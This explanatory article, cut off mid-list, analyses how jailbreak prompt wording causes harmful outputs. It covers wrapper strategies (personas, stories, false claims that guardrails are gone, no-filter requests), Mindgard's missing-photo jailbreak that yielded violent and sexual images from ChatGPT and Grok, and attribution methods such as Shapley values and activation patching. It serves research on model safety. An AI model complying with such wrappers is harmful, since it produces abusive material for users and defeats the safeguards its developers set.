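# How the wording of jailbreak prompts relates to the harmful outputs of generative models

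## What does it mean to say that a prompt's wording caused a harmful output?

A jailbreak prompt is an input that gets a generative AI model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a sexual image of a real person. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, describes the aim as getting a language model to "ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour. It lists common strategies such as giving the model a role, placing the forbidden material in a story, demanding a rigid output format and disguising the text by translation or encoding. MITRE also counts tampering with a model's internal parameters as jailbreaking, although this needs no special wording.

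Saying that a jailbreak prompt's wording caused a harmful output can mean that the words described something harmful and the model produced what they described. It can also mean that the words stopped the model from refusing, and the harmful material then came from the model. A filter that searches prompts for harmful descriptions will miss a prompt of the second kind if it contains no such description.

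### From prompt to output

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for teaching non-experts how these models work. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a loop. A neural network takes the prompt and any output so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the system appends it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how likely the sampler is to choose a token other than the most probable one.

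A prompt determines a probability distribution over outputs, and the user sees one draw from it, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Image generators also involve random draws.

### Refusal training and filters

Developers teach a model to refuse through further training after it has learned to produce text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply fully with prompts judged safe and to decline those judged unsafe, based on the intent each prompt conveyed. The paper gives an example of two prompts that ask for the same technical data on igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one written like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened by bluntly stating the aim.

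For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the focus of training from the prompt to the output. Training now scores each response between 0 and 1 for safety and for helpfulness and multiplies the two scores, so a response that scores zero for safety gets a combined score of zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way can also give general guidance while leaving out operational detail. Compliance is then a matter of degree, and counting compliant responses requires choosing a cut-off.

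Companies also place separate filters around the model. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that check a request before generation and a monitor that checks the finished image. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules, 685 of 3,112 images broke them. The prompt check flagged 529 of these cases, the image check flagged 598, and the two together caught 658. The other 156 images that broke the rules came from requests the prompt check had not flagged.

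Filters make it harder to tell what caused an output, because a user often cannot tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and that users experience this as the model refusing. A prompt may also get past a filter without changing the model's own behaviour.

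### Request and wrapper

Suppose a developer trains a cooking assistant to refuse all pancake recipes. A user who types "give me a pancake recipe" gets a refusal. The user then puts the same sentence into a scene where a retired chef teaches an apprentice, and asks for the answer in numbered steps. The sentence about pancakes is the request, the part of the prompt that names what the user wants. The scene and the instruction about numbered steps are the wrapper.

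*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divides wrappers more finely, into a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and a suffix that holds the task, the rules and the output instructions. It also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format. This lets the researchers change either the wrapper or the request while keeping the other the same.

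Real prompts do not always divide so neatly. A user might ask for "the flat thing you fry on Shrove Tuesday", which rewords the request itself, or describe a breakfast scene that implies pancakes without asking for them. Unrequested content is harmful material that no part of the prompt named, and it is the hardest kind to trace to the prompt's wording.

### Wording as a cause

Every output depends on both the prompt and the model. The chef scene can produce a recipe only if the model has seen recipes, and even then the model needs a prompt. The claim that a prompt's wording caused an output can sensibly be understood as a counterfactual claim that the same model would have produced a different output if the wording had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the best-known version of this idea to the philosopher David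 Lewis, who thought of a cause as something that makes a difference to what happens.

Random sampling requires a looser version, which Lewis supplied. An effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. His example is a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. Someone who turns up a dial that makes the explosion more likely is a cause of it, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway. In the same sense, the chef scene causes the recipe if it makes recipes appear much more often, even if the bare request would occasionally have produced one.

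A stricter claim is about what the model would have written in one particular case if one word had been different and the sampler's random draws had been the same. An ordinary sampler can't be used to determine this. Chatzi and colleagues do so by storing the state of the random number generator at each step and reusing it with the altered text. But the result depends on their model of the sampler, because different sampling mechanisms can match the same token probabilities and still produce different counterfactual texts. Comparing the rates of harmful output over many samples avoids this problem.

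A claim that a prompt's wording caused a harmful output also has to specify the alternative wording it is being compared with. Researchers can measure the effect of a jailbreak wrapper, the text placed around a harmful request, by comparing the outputs with and without it. To measure the effect of the request itself, they can keep the wrapper and substitute a harmless request. Both comparisons may show a large effect, in which case the wrapper and the request were both causes.

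Deleting parts of a prompt one at a time can also mislead us about which part caused the output. Suppose a wrapper contains a story and a claim of permission. If either would have been enough, deleting one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and their standard example is several assassins shooting the same victim at once. If the story and the claim work only together, deleting either one removes the whole effect, so each appears to be solely responsible.

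### Changing the model's internal state instead of the words

Researchers can run the same kind of test without changing the prompt. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, along which the concept varies. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reviews work that has found such directions for harmfulness and for refusal.

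Ablation means removing something and measuring what changes. In the simplest form, a researcher sets part of a model's hidden state to zero, but they can also subtract only the component along one direction. If removing the refusal direction makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, that direction was contributing to the refusals.

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two harmless prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A researcher records a hidden state during the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it at the same layer and position in the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris", that one state was enough to change the answer. Researchers can apply the method to jailbreaks by copying states from a run that ended in refusal into a run that ended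 in compliance, without changing the wording of the jailbreak prompt.

What activation patching shows depends on the direction of copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that restoring a behaviour by inserting states shows that those states were sufficient for it, whereas breaking a behaviour by replacing states shows that the original states were necessary. Neither result implies the other. If two components can each do a job alone, disrupting one of them shows no effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that, for an idealised class of interactions, patching one site at a time could not detect 30.0% of the class's dimensions with two sites, or 71.4% with five. A null result from a single patch is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

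### Compliance and content

The chance of a harmful output splits into two factors:

P(harmful output y | prompt x) = P(comply | x) × P(y | x, comply)

The compliance factor, P(comply | x), is the chance that the model supplies what the prompt asked for. The content factor, P(y | x, comply), is the chance that a complying answer contains this particular harmful material. Here y is best read as a kind of output, such as "a pancake recipe", because any exact sequence of words has a tiny probability. The equation is a rule of probability, so it holds for any model, provided that every output of kind y counts as compliance.

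Some invented numbers show its use. Suppose the cooking assistant has to refuse waffle recipes as well.

| Prompt | Compliance factor | Content factor (pancakes) | Chance of a pancake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request for pancakes | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| The same request in the chef wrapper | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| A request for waffles in the chef wrapper | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |

Adding the wrapper makes a pancake recipe 80 times as likely, entirely by raising the compliance factor. Replacing pancakes with waffles in the request makes a pancake recipe 45 times less likely, entirely by lowering the content factor. For any two prompts, the ratio of the final probabilities is the product of the two factors' ratios, so the effect of the wording is well defined once we specify which prompts we are comparing. It can still be hard to measure. If a model complies with the bare request once in a hundred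 runs, a thousand runs yield only ten answers from which to estimate the content factor.

Scoring rules for jailbreaks separate refusal from the content of the answer. The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scores whether the model refused and, separately, how specific and convincing its answer was. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the resulting formula as one minus the refusal score, multiplied by the average of the other two scores after rescaling. That average measures answer quality and is not a probability, but it distinguishes a model that stops refusing from one that delivers something harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues also count refusals and harmful compliance separately, because some responses are neither.

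### Two views of the same prompt

On one view, the output follows from what the prompt's words state or imply. The model responds to a jailbreak prompt as it does to any other, by producing a likely continuation. A scene with a teaching chef leads to a recipe because teaching chefs give recipes. This view easily explains why answers are about the thing requested. It also fits the o3 example, where two phrasings of one question conveyed different intentions and were treated differently.

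On the other view, the words override the model's refusal without specifying the harmful content, which the model supplies from what it learned in training. The best support for this would be a single wrapper that works for many unrelated requests. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. The fixed words of a universal jailbreak can hardly describe all the different harmful outputs they lead to.

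Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, give the override view a mathematical form. They study prompts that contain sample exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and they treat the model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. Each sample exchange is evidence that shifts weight towards the harmful mode. The chance of a harmful output is

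p_s + (p_h − p_s) × P(harmful mode | context)

where p_s and p_h are the chances of harmful output in the safe and the harmful mode. If the safe mode never produces harm, p_s is zero and the expression becomes a product of two factors, of which the context moves only the weight on the harmful mode. As support, Zhang and colleagues report that two clusters fit the hidden states of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, better than one, three or four. That is some evidence for two modes, though it does not establish that the context leaves the content of each mode alone.

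Both views can be right about the same prompt, with the override explaining the compliance factor and the meaning of the words explaining the content factor. In the pancake table, the wrapper accounts for compliance and the request accounts for content. In real prompts, either part can affect both factors. The phrasing of the request changed o3's compliance, and a wrapper that assigns a role or demands detail can change the content as well.

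The views differ most over content the prompt did not request. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that one image jailbreak never explicitly requested such pictures. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), the prompt led the model to treat a missing original image as extremely graphic. A prompt can imply content it does not name. One way to separate the explanations is to remove the implication, keep the rest of the prompt, and count how often the model complies and how often the harmful material still appears.

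## What happened when ChatGPT was asked to restore a photo that was not there?

By early May 2026, users of the social network X were sharing a joke prompt that told ChatGPT to restore an attached photo, though nothing was attached. For some users, ChatGPT made up a picture, often an eerie one, instead of asking for the file. In July, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported in its post *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that changing a word or two of the prompt led to images of sexual abuse, torture and killing. Mindgard says it never requested such material, though its critics say the wording implied it.

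### The joke prompt

Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (2026) credits the discovery to an X user, Kris Kashtanova. When the outlet's reporter tried the prompt in June, ChatGPT replied that there was no image, even after the reporter insisted there was one. The reporter then uploaded a blank white image and asked ChatGPT to restore it, and ChatGPT produced strange and sometimes disgusting pictures. Google's Gemini returned the blank image unchanged but generated pictures when nothing was attached. Most were odd and fairly harmless, but the third was so disturbing that the outlet decided not to publish it.

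Android Authority suggests that the prompt worked because it ordered the model to create an image and banned it from asking questions. This is plausible, because the natural response to a missing file is to ask for it. This explanation would account for why the models produced a picture, but not why the picture was unsettling, since a beach or a family portrait would also have satisfied both instructions.

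The reporter also asked ChatGPT what had happened, and it answered that it had hallucinated a scene because the upload contained nothing to recover. A chatbot generates such explanations afterwards, in the same way as any other text, so this answer is poor evidence of how it made the image.

### Mindgard's changes

Accounts differ on how much the changes to the prompt mattered. Mindgard describes the original prompt's images as merely uncanny and the altered prompt's as objectionable. In *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images*, Adepu reports that many of the original prompt's images were already highly sexualised, and that small alterations made the results progressively more violent. In both accounts, the new words changed the kind of image ChatGPT produced, so they affected the content factor in the two-factor equation.

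Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and published its first account in June. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not replied by then. The researcher Jim Nightingale wrote in the June post that the results left him in tears. He also argued that a dead woman in one image must be based on a real person or a composite of several murdered women. One reader objected that image generators can combine separate things they have learned, so they might produce a violent scene from non-violent material. A convincing picture of a murder is therefore weak evidence that the training data contained a similar photograph.

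In July Mindgard wrote that ChatGPT had generated the material "of its own volition in response to an open-ended prompt". In the same sentence, Mindgard acknowledged that the prompt told the model its guardrails were gone and it could generate without restriction. This false claim of permission is a common kind of jailbreak wrapper, and it is hard to reconcile with Adepu's statement that the prompts made no obvious attempt to circumvent safety controls.

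The images also don't support the word "volition." A model that has to produce a picture from an empty request will fill the frame with something, and it can do so without wanting anything. The interesting question is why the pictures were so often violent or sexual, if they were.

### What the wording implied

Readers of the June post argued about this on a technology forum. Critics pointed out that some versions of the prompt described the missing photo as graphic or violent. One compared this to an email that describes such a photo but lacks the attachment, and said the recipient would hardly imagine something pleasant. On this reading, the model followed the prompt, and the only failure was that the filters allowed the result.

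Others replied that the first version in the post named no kind of content, and that the later versions only made the results worse. The critics answered that even the first version apologised for the photo's content and asked the model not to censor or filter it, and they asked why anyone would say that about an innocent picture. One reader replied that people apologise for a photo of themselves in a swimsuit, a revolting meal or a mess the cat made, none of which suggests a victim of sexual violence.

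The wording described in these accounts gives away progressively more about the photo:

| What the prompt told the model | What this implied about the photo | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the photo, ask no questions and create an image | Nothing | Android Authority |
| The user apologises for the photo's content | It may offend someone | Readers of the June post |
| The guardrails are gone, or the model should not filter the photo | A filter would normally block it | Mindgard and readers |
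| The photo is graphic or violent | The kind of content | Malwarebytes and readers |

A hint can make harmful content much more likely without naming it. Suppose that one in a hundred photos that people want restored is gory or sexually explicit. Suppose also that half the people sending such photos ask for no filtering, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unseen photo is gory or explicit, given that the sender asked for no filtering, is

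(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

The hint raises the chance from 1% to about 34%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT's image generation follows this calculation. But a model that has learned which pictures people apologise for, or want left unfiltered, could produce harmful images even when the prompt contains no violent or sexual words.

The critics' argument is therefore stronger than it may look, even for the first version, but it doesn't explain everything. A request not to filter a photo fits a photo of surgery or war as well as it fits one of an assault. Three of the ChatGPT images that Mindgard describes show a dead woman, a man sexually assaulting a woman and a frightened woman tied up in a basement. If ChatGPT's outputs did concentrate on abused women, the hint alone would not explain it, and the model's own defaults might help explain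 it. But Mindgard selected the images it published, so we can't infer from them what was typical.

The Gemini image that Android Authority withheld is some evidence from outside Mindgard that a version close to the original joke can produce disturbing content. But it was one image from an informal test, and even the original joke may have contained a hint.

### OpenAI's response

When the BBC asked about the images, OpenAI said it used multiple safeguards to prevent such output, according to Malwarebytes. Adepu reports that OpenAI was investigating and had already added safeguards against similar prompts. It was also working to make ChatGPT ask for a missing image instead of inventing one.

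With that last change, the model would no longer have to make something up, whatever hints the prompt contains. The change might not help if the user uploads a blank image, as Android Authority's reporter did. It also would not change the model's defaults, so another underspecified request might still produce the same kind of picture.

Mindgard tested ChatGPT again and found that minor rewordings still worked. It inferred that OpenAI had added a simple classifier and not addressed the model's underlying tendency. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard had used a different technique in February of the same year to produce nude images and then put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard changed the prompt slightly and still got concerning images. Both cases suggest that OpenAI's fixes depended too much on particular wording. The later fix may not have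 been a classifier, though, because a model retrained on a few examples of a bad prompt could also fail on a rewording.

Several forum readers wondered whether OpenAI checked finished images at all. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, says that it does. If those checks were running during Mindgard's tests, a harmful image could reach the researchers only if the model produced it and both the prompt check and the image check missed it. Any explanation of the outputs therefore has to cover both missed checks as well as the model's behaviour. A prompt that only hints at its content seems well suited to passing the prompt check. It is less clear how such a prompt would get a plainly violent picture past the image check, which examines the picture itself.

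In OpenAI's test with prompts designed to break the rules, 27 of 3,112 images (about one in 115) broke them and passed both checks, according to the system card. In thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the prompt before producing the image, 58 of 6,944 did so (about one in 120). The prompt check caught fewer than half of the rule-breaking images in thinking mode, compared with 77% in the ordinary mode.

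If Mindgard's prompt did no better than OpenAI's test prompts, with each attempt having an independent one-in-115 chance of success, a tester would still have a 58% chance of getting at least one prohibited image in 100 attempts and a 93% chance in 300. A handful of shocking pictures shows that the safeguards can fail, but we would need to know how many attempts they took to judge whether this prompt was unusually good at defeating them.

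### The same prompt on Grok

Mindgard says it found the problem in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, on 11 June. It reported the issue the next day and received an automated reply. In its July post, it said the prompt and its variations also worked on various other models, but it gave details only for Grok.

ChatGPT's and Grok's images reportedly looked quite different. Mindgard compared ChatGPT's output to leaked crime scene photographs and illicit phone footage, and found its sexual images amateurish and degrading. Grok's violent images were more like scenes from a horror film, and its sexual ones resembled studio photographs in a men's magazine. Axios also described Grok's images as more stylised.

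The difference between the two models' outputs is probably Mindgard's best evidence that the model contributes to the content, because the same words can't alone have determined different material. Critics can accept this and still argue that the wording matters. Two image generators asked for a house will draw different houses, but the word "house" influences both drawings. Similarly, the wording could determine that an image is graphic, while each model supplies its own version. It is also unclear whether Mindgard used the same wording and the same number of attempts for both systems. If ChatGPT received more of the prompt versions that described the photo as violent, that alone could make its images look worse.

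Mindgard attributes the images to training data and argues that guardrails can't reliably keep offensive material from resurfacing once a model has learned from it. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, was more cautious about the difference in style, telling Axios only that it could stem from the training materials. Later training may also have pushed one model towards a polished look. Grok's filters might block realistic violence more often than stylised violence, so testers would mostly see the stylised kind. In ChatGPT's thinking mode, the explicit details could also come from the reasoning step that turns a basic prompt into a finished image. Mindgard's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only the finished images.

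Grok's terms of service, as quoted by Axios, include a warning that users who choose certain features or "input suggestive or coarse language" may get responses involving sexual situations or violence. Mindgard's critics similarly attribute such output to suggestive wording. However, the clause refers to dialogue, not images, and a legal warning about possible output is not evidence of how the prompt worked.

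The result is also harder to interpret because Grok is generally permissive. Malwarebytes cites tests in which Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 relevant prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, even when reporters said the people pictured had not consented. If a model often produces sexualised images when asked, getting one from a vague prompt is weak evidence that the prompt overrode a refusal. The violent images are stronger evidence, but only if Grok would normally have refused to make them.

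### Failed attempts and missing counts

Axios reviewed the prompt and tried it on Grok, which repeatedly refused to generate an image. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it shared a video of the jailbreak working. Both accounts could be accurate, since a prompt that works on average once in twenty attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. But "eventually" sets no limit on the number of attempts, so the claim is almost impossible to test unless Mindgard says how many it took.

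At least three forum readers also failed to reproduce the ChatGPT result. Two said ChatGPT told them there was no image or asked them to upload one, as it first did with Android Authority's reporter. One wondered whether OpenAI had already fixed the problem. If it had, these failures would not be evidence about what happened in May. Another reader suggested that ChatGPT might draw on a user's earlier conversations. A researcher who spends days asking for gore could then get more of it from a vague prompt than a new user would. Running each attempt from a fresh account would prevent this.

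Android Authority, Axios and the forum readers made informal attempts, none of which was a controlled replication. Mindgard has published selected images without saying how many it generated, how many were harmless or which version of the prompt produced each one. It also has not published an ablation that removes the prompt's hints one at a time over many runs, so nobody can say whether the apology, the claim that the guardrails were gone, the description of the photo or the model's own defaults led to the harmful images.

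Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells independent red teaming, which means attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses, and its July post advises organisations to commission this service. That is a good reason to want the missing numbers, but not to think Mindgard invented the images. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards, and Android Authority got a disturbing picture from Gemini without Mindgard's help.

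## How can an output be traced to parts of the prompt?

Finding out which hint in Mindgard's photo prompt led to the violent images would require varying the hints and counting how often violent images result. Prompt attribution builds on this idea by dividing a prompt into parts, such as tokens, sentences or a persona, and scoring how much each part contributed to an output.

Researchers first choose a number f(x) that describes how the model responds to a prompt x. One choice is the compliance rate among sampled answers. This is usually what we want to know about a jailbreak, but estimating it takes many answers. Another choice is the probability of one particular answer, which researchers can calculate from a single run because a language model assigns a probability to each token of any text it is given. Many methods use only the probability of the answer's first token.

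The choice of f affects whether the scores measure compliance or content. A score for the first words of an answer mostly measures compliance. To study content, researchers can hold the start of a complying answer fixed and ask which parts of the prompt made a later statement likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution for single statements this way. But the start of the answer already carries information from the prompt. Once an answer has mentioned pancakes, deleting "pancake" from the prompt may barely change the rest of the recipe, even though the answer would never have mentioned pancakes without it.

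### Deleting or replacing a part

The simplest score for part i is the change in f when someone deletes it:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

A deletion test on n parts takes n + 1 runs if f is a probability. If f is a compliance rate estimated from 100 answers, a wrapper of 20 sentences requires 2,100 answers. Researchers can save runs by deleting several tokens at once. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, sorts tokens into at most 20 groups, so a deletion test takes at most 21 runs. Researchers can also run the deletions on a smaller model, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that the scores then match the original model's less closely.

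When two parts of a prompt overdetermine an answer, both get a score of zero. Deletion can also leave unnatural text. Suppose a wrapper tells the model to stay in character, and a researcher deletes the sentence that describes the character. The model now has an instruction that refers to nobody, and any change in its output may be a reaction to the odd prompt. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

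- Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove whole sentences, which usually leaves grammatical text.
- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites sentences with the token that normally marks the end of a text.
- *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves every token in place but blocks the model from using some of them, because removing tokens would shift the positions of the others.
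- ReAGent, a method that Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, include in their tests, uses a second language model to suggest plausible replacements.

These procedures ask slightly different questions, so they can give different scores for the same word.

Replacing a word keeps the text natural, but the result depends on the choice of substitute. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced sensitive words such as "kill" with neutral ones such as "love" in five prompts and measured the effect on the model's refusal. The effect was smaller in a model trained to reflect on risky requests before answering. But one of the prompts asked how to kill a person, and changing "kill" to "love" changes the request itself, so the test can't distinguish a reaction to the word from a reaction to what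 the user wanted. Five prompts are also too few to generalise from.

### One wrapper, three answers

Suppose the wrapper around a harmful request consists of a persona P, a scenario S and rules for the answer U. A researcher combines the same request with every subset of these parts and measures how often the model complies with each version. The rates in this example are invented, although Chowdhury and colleagues did run experiments on role-play prompts.

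| Wrapper parts included | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| P | 0.05 |
| S | 0.05 |
| U | 0.10 |
| P and S | 0.10 |
| P and U | 0.20 |
| S and U | 0.60 |
| P, S and U | 0.62 |

The full wrapper raises compliance by 0.60. There are at least three reasonable ways to say how much each part contributed:

| Part | Adding it to the bare request | Removing it from the full wrapper | Shapley value |
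|---|---|---|---|
| Persona P | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.042 |
| Scenario S | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.242 |
| Rules U | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.317 |
| Sum | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The answers differ mainly because the scenario and the rules interact. The scenario alone raises compliance by 0.03 and the rules alone raise it by 0.08, but together they raise it by 0.58, which is 0.47 more than the sum of their separate effects.

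Adding one part at a time misses this 0.47 because the scenario and the rules are never present together. Removing one part at a time counts it twice because removing either the scenario or the rules breaks the combination. The first column therefore sums to much less than 0.60, and the second to much more.

Both columns are correct, but the first shows whether the scenario is dangerous by itself, while the second shows whether deleting the scenario would stop this particular prompt from working.

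### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a prompt, one adds the wrapper's parts one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much compliance rises with each addition. A part's Shapley value is the average rise from adding it.

Three parts have six possible orders. The scenario comes first in two of them and adds 0.03 each time. It comes second after the persona in one, adding 0.05, and second after the rules in another, adding 0.50. It comes last in two and adds 0.42 each time. The average is

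(0.03 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.50 + 0.42 + 0.42) / 6 ≈ 0.242

The general formula for n parts is

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [f(T with i) − f(T)]

where the sum covers every set T of the other parts, |T| is the number of parts in T, and f(T) is the result with only those parts present. The values always add up to the total effect, which makes it reasonable to call them shares.

The method divides the 0.47 equally between the scenario and the rules, which is fair but hides their interaction. This scenario has almost no effect without the rules, yet it gets the same Shapley value as a scenario that would raise compliance by 0.242 regardless of what else the prompt contained.

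Exact Shapley values also require a result for every combination of parts. A prompt split into three parts has 8 combinations, and one split into 20 has more than a million. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations. KernelSHAP, which *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) describes, does this by fitting a simple linear model with specially chosen weights. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact values quickly by applying the formula to a nearest-neighbour model, which makes predictions from similar stored examples. These values are exact for the nearest-neighbour model but may not be for the language model.

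Random sampling of answers also adds error. In the example, the persona's removal score depends on the difference between 0.62 and 0.60. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error of this difference is about 0.07, so the researcher could easily conclude that the persona reduces compliance. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,800 answers per prompt. Using the probability of one fixed answer avoids this noise, but the scores may not apply to other ways of complying.

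### Gradients and integrated gradients

Researchers can also use gradients to score tokens without deleting any. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how quickly f would change if those numbers changed slightly. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token. Researchers can use the gradient's size as the score, or multiply the gradient by the embedding to get a score that can be positive or negative.

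A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, and deleting a word is a large change. If a model is almost certain to refuse, slightly changing any single word may have no effect, even if deleting that word would lead the model to answer.

Integrated gradients address this by averaging over a path. The method starts from a baseline, often an input whose embeddings are all zero, and moves towards the real prompt in K steps:

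IG(i) = (e_i − e′_i) · (1/K) Σ ∂f(e′ + (k/K)(e − e′)) / ∂e_i

Here e holds the embeddings of the real prompt, e′ holds those of the baseline, and the sum runs from k = 1 to K. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference in f between the prompt and the baseline. The method requires K gradient calculations, and Huang and Chan used 16. The baseline and the points along the path don't correspond to any text a user could write, so integrated gradients also have a version of the unnatural-text problem.

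*JailNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether jailbreaks can make models write fake news, used integrated gradients to attribute outputs to three parts of its prompts, which were the original instruction, the added jailbreak text and the real news article. The jailbreak text's share of the attribution was between 0.22 and 0.31 for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and between 0.37 and 0.48 for six open-weight models. Models with a larger jailbreak share tended to comply more often, while those with a larger share for the original instruction tended to write more harmful articles. The paper concludes that the jailbreak text matters more for success and the original instruction more for quality.

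This would fit the idea that the wrapper determines whether a model complies and the request determines what it writes. However, the gradients came from a second model that judged the finished articles, so they show which words influenced the judge's rating, not which words made the first model write the article. The judging instructions printed in the paper include the real and the fake article but not the jailbreak text, so it is unclear how the judge used that text at all. The comparison also covers only nine models, which differ in many other ways.

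### Why "Sure" rather than "Sorry"?

A plain attribution score can be unhelpful because many features of a prompt affect the next token. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Plain scores often highlight the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which must be followed by a verb ending in "-ing", but this doesn't explain why the verb was "barking".

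Contrastive attribution asks why the model chose one token over another, called the foil. If the foil is "crying", the important word is "dog". If it is "walking", the important word is "stop". For deletion, the contrastive score is

score(i) = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

where q is the model's output for a token. The same subtraction works for gradients. It costs little extra, because one run gives the values for both tokens.

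For a jailbreak, the target could be "Sure" and the foil "Sorry". The marker that opens the assistant's turn makes both words more likely, because both are common ways to start an answer. A plain score for "Sure" would include the marker's effect. The contrastive score mostly cancels that effect and leaves the words that favour compliance over refusal.

A model can refuse without saying "Sorry", so *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares a set of eight refusal tokens, including "cannot" and "apologize", with a set of eight compliance tokens, including "Here" and "Step". It repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of control sets of other tokens to check whether the effect is specific to refusal.

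The refusal set includes "I", which could also start a friendly answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this by looking at how two models began their answers to questions about dangerous topics. "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its other answers. The right tokens depend on the model, since the set for Qwen3-8B also had to include "As", which begins refusals like "As a language model".

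### When the first token is misleading

Even a well-chosen opening is an imperfect measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured refusal by the probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin its response with "I can't". This measure accounted for about 88% of the refusals among responses to 11,000 prompts. But when one refused prompt is compared with one answered prompt, the refused prompt has the higher probability only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

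First-token scores can fail for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful requests from two such models, both based on DeepSeek-R1. Most responses began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. A score for these words would be little help in identifying which part of the prompt led the model to comply or refuse.

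The importance of a part of the prompt can also change within one answer. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) placed a short instruction, such as a reminder to be a good assistant, before benign prompts and jailbreak prompts. They then used gradients to measure the instruction's influence on the open model Vicuna 7B. For the first token of the answer, the instruction contributed more in benign prompts than in jailbreak prompts. The difference was smaller when they averaged over the first five or ten tokens.

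Part of this difference might come from prompt length. Chen and colleagues multiply the instruction's share by a correction for length, √(total tokens / instruction tokens). If every token mattered equally, a 10-token instruction would score 0.45 in a 50-token prompt but 0.20 in a 250-token prompt. Longer jailbreak prompts would therefore lower the score even if the model used the instruction in the same way. But length alone can't explain why the gap shrinks for later tokens.

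### Fitted surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple formula that imitates how the language model responds to deletions. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, builds one in three steps:

1. Delete random sets of sentences from the text given to the model, so that each sentence has a 50% chance of staying.
2. For each shortened text, measure the probability p of the original answer.
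3. Fit the formula log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ w_i v_i, where v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not.

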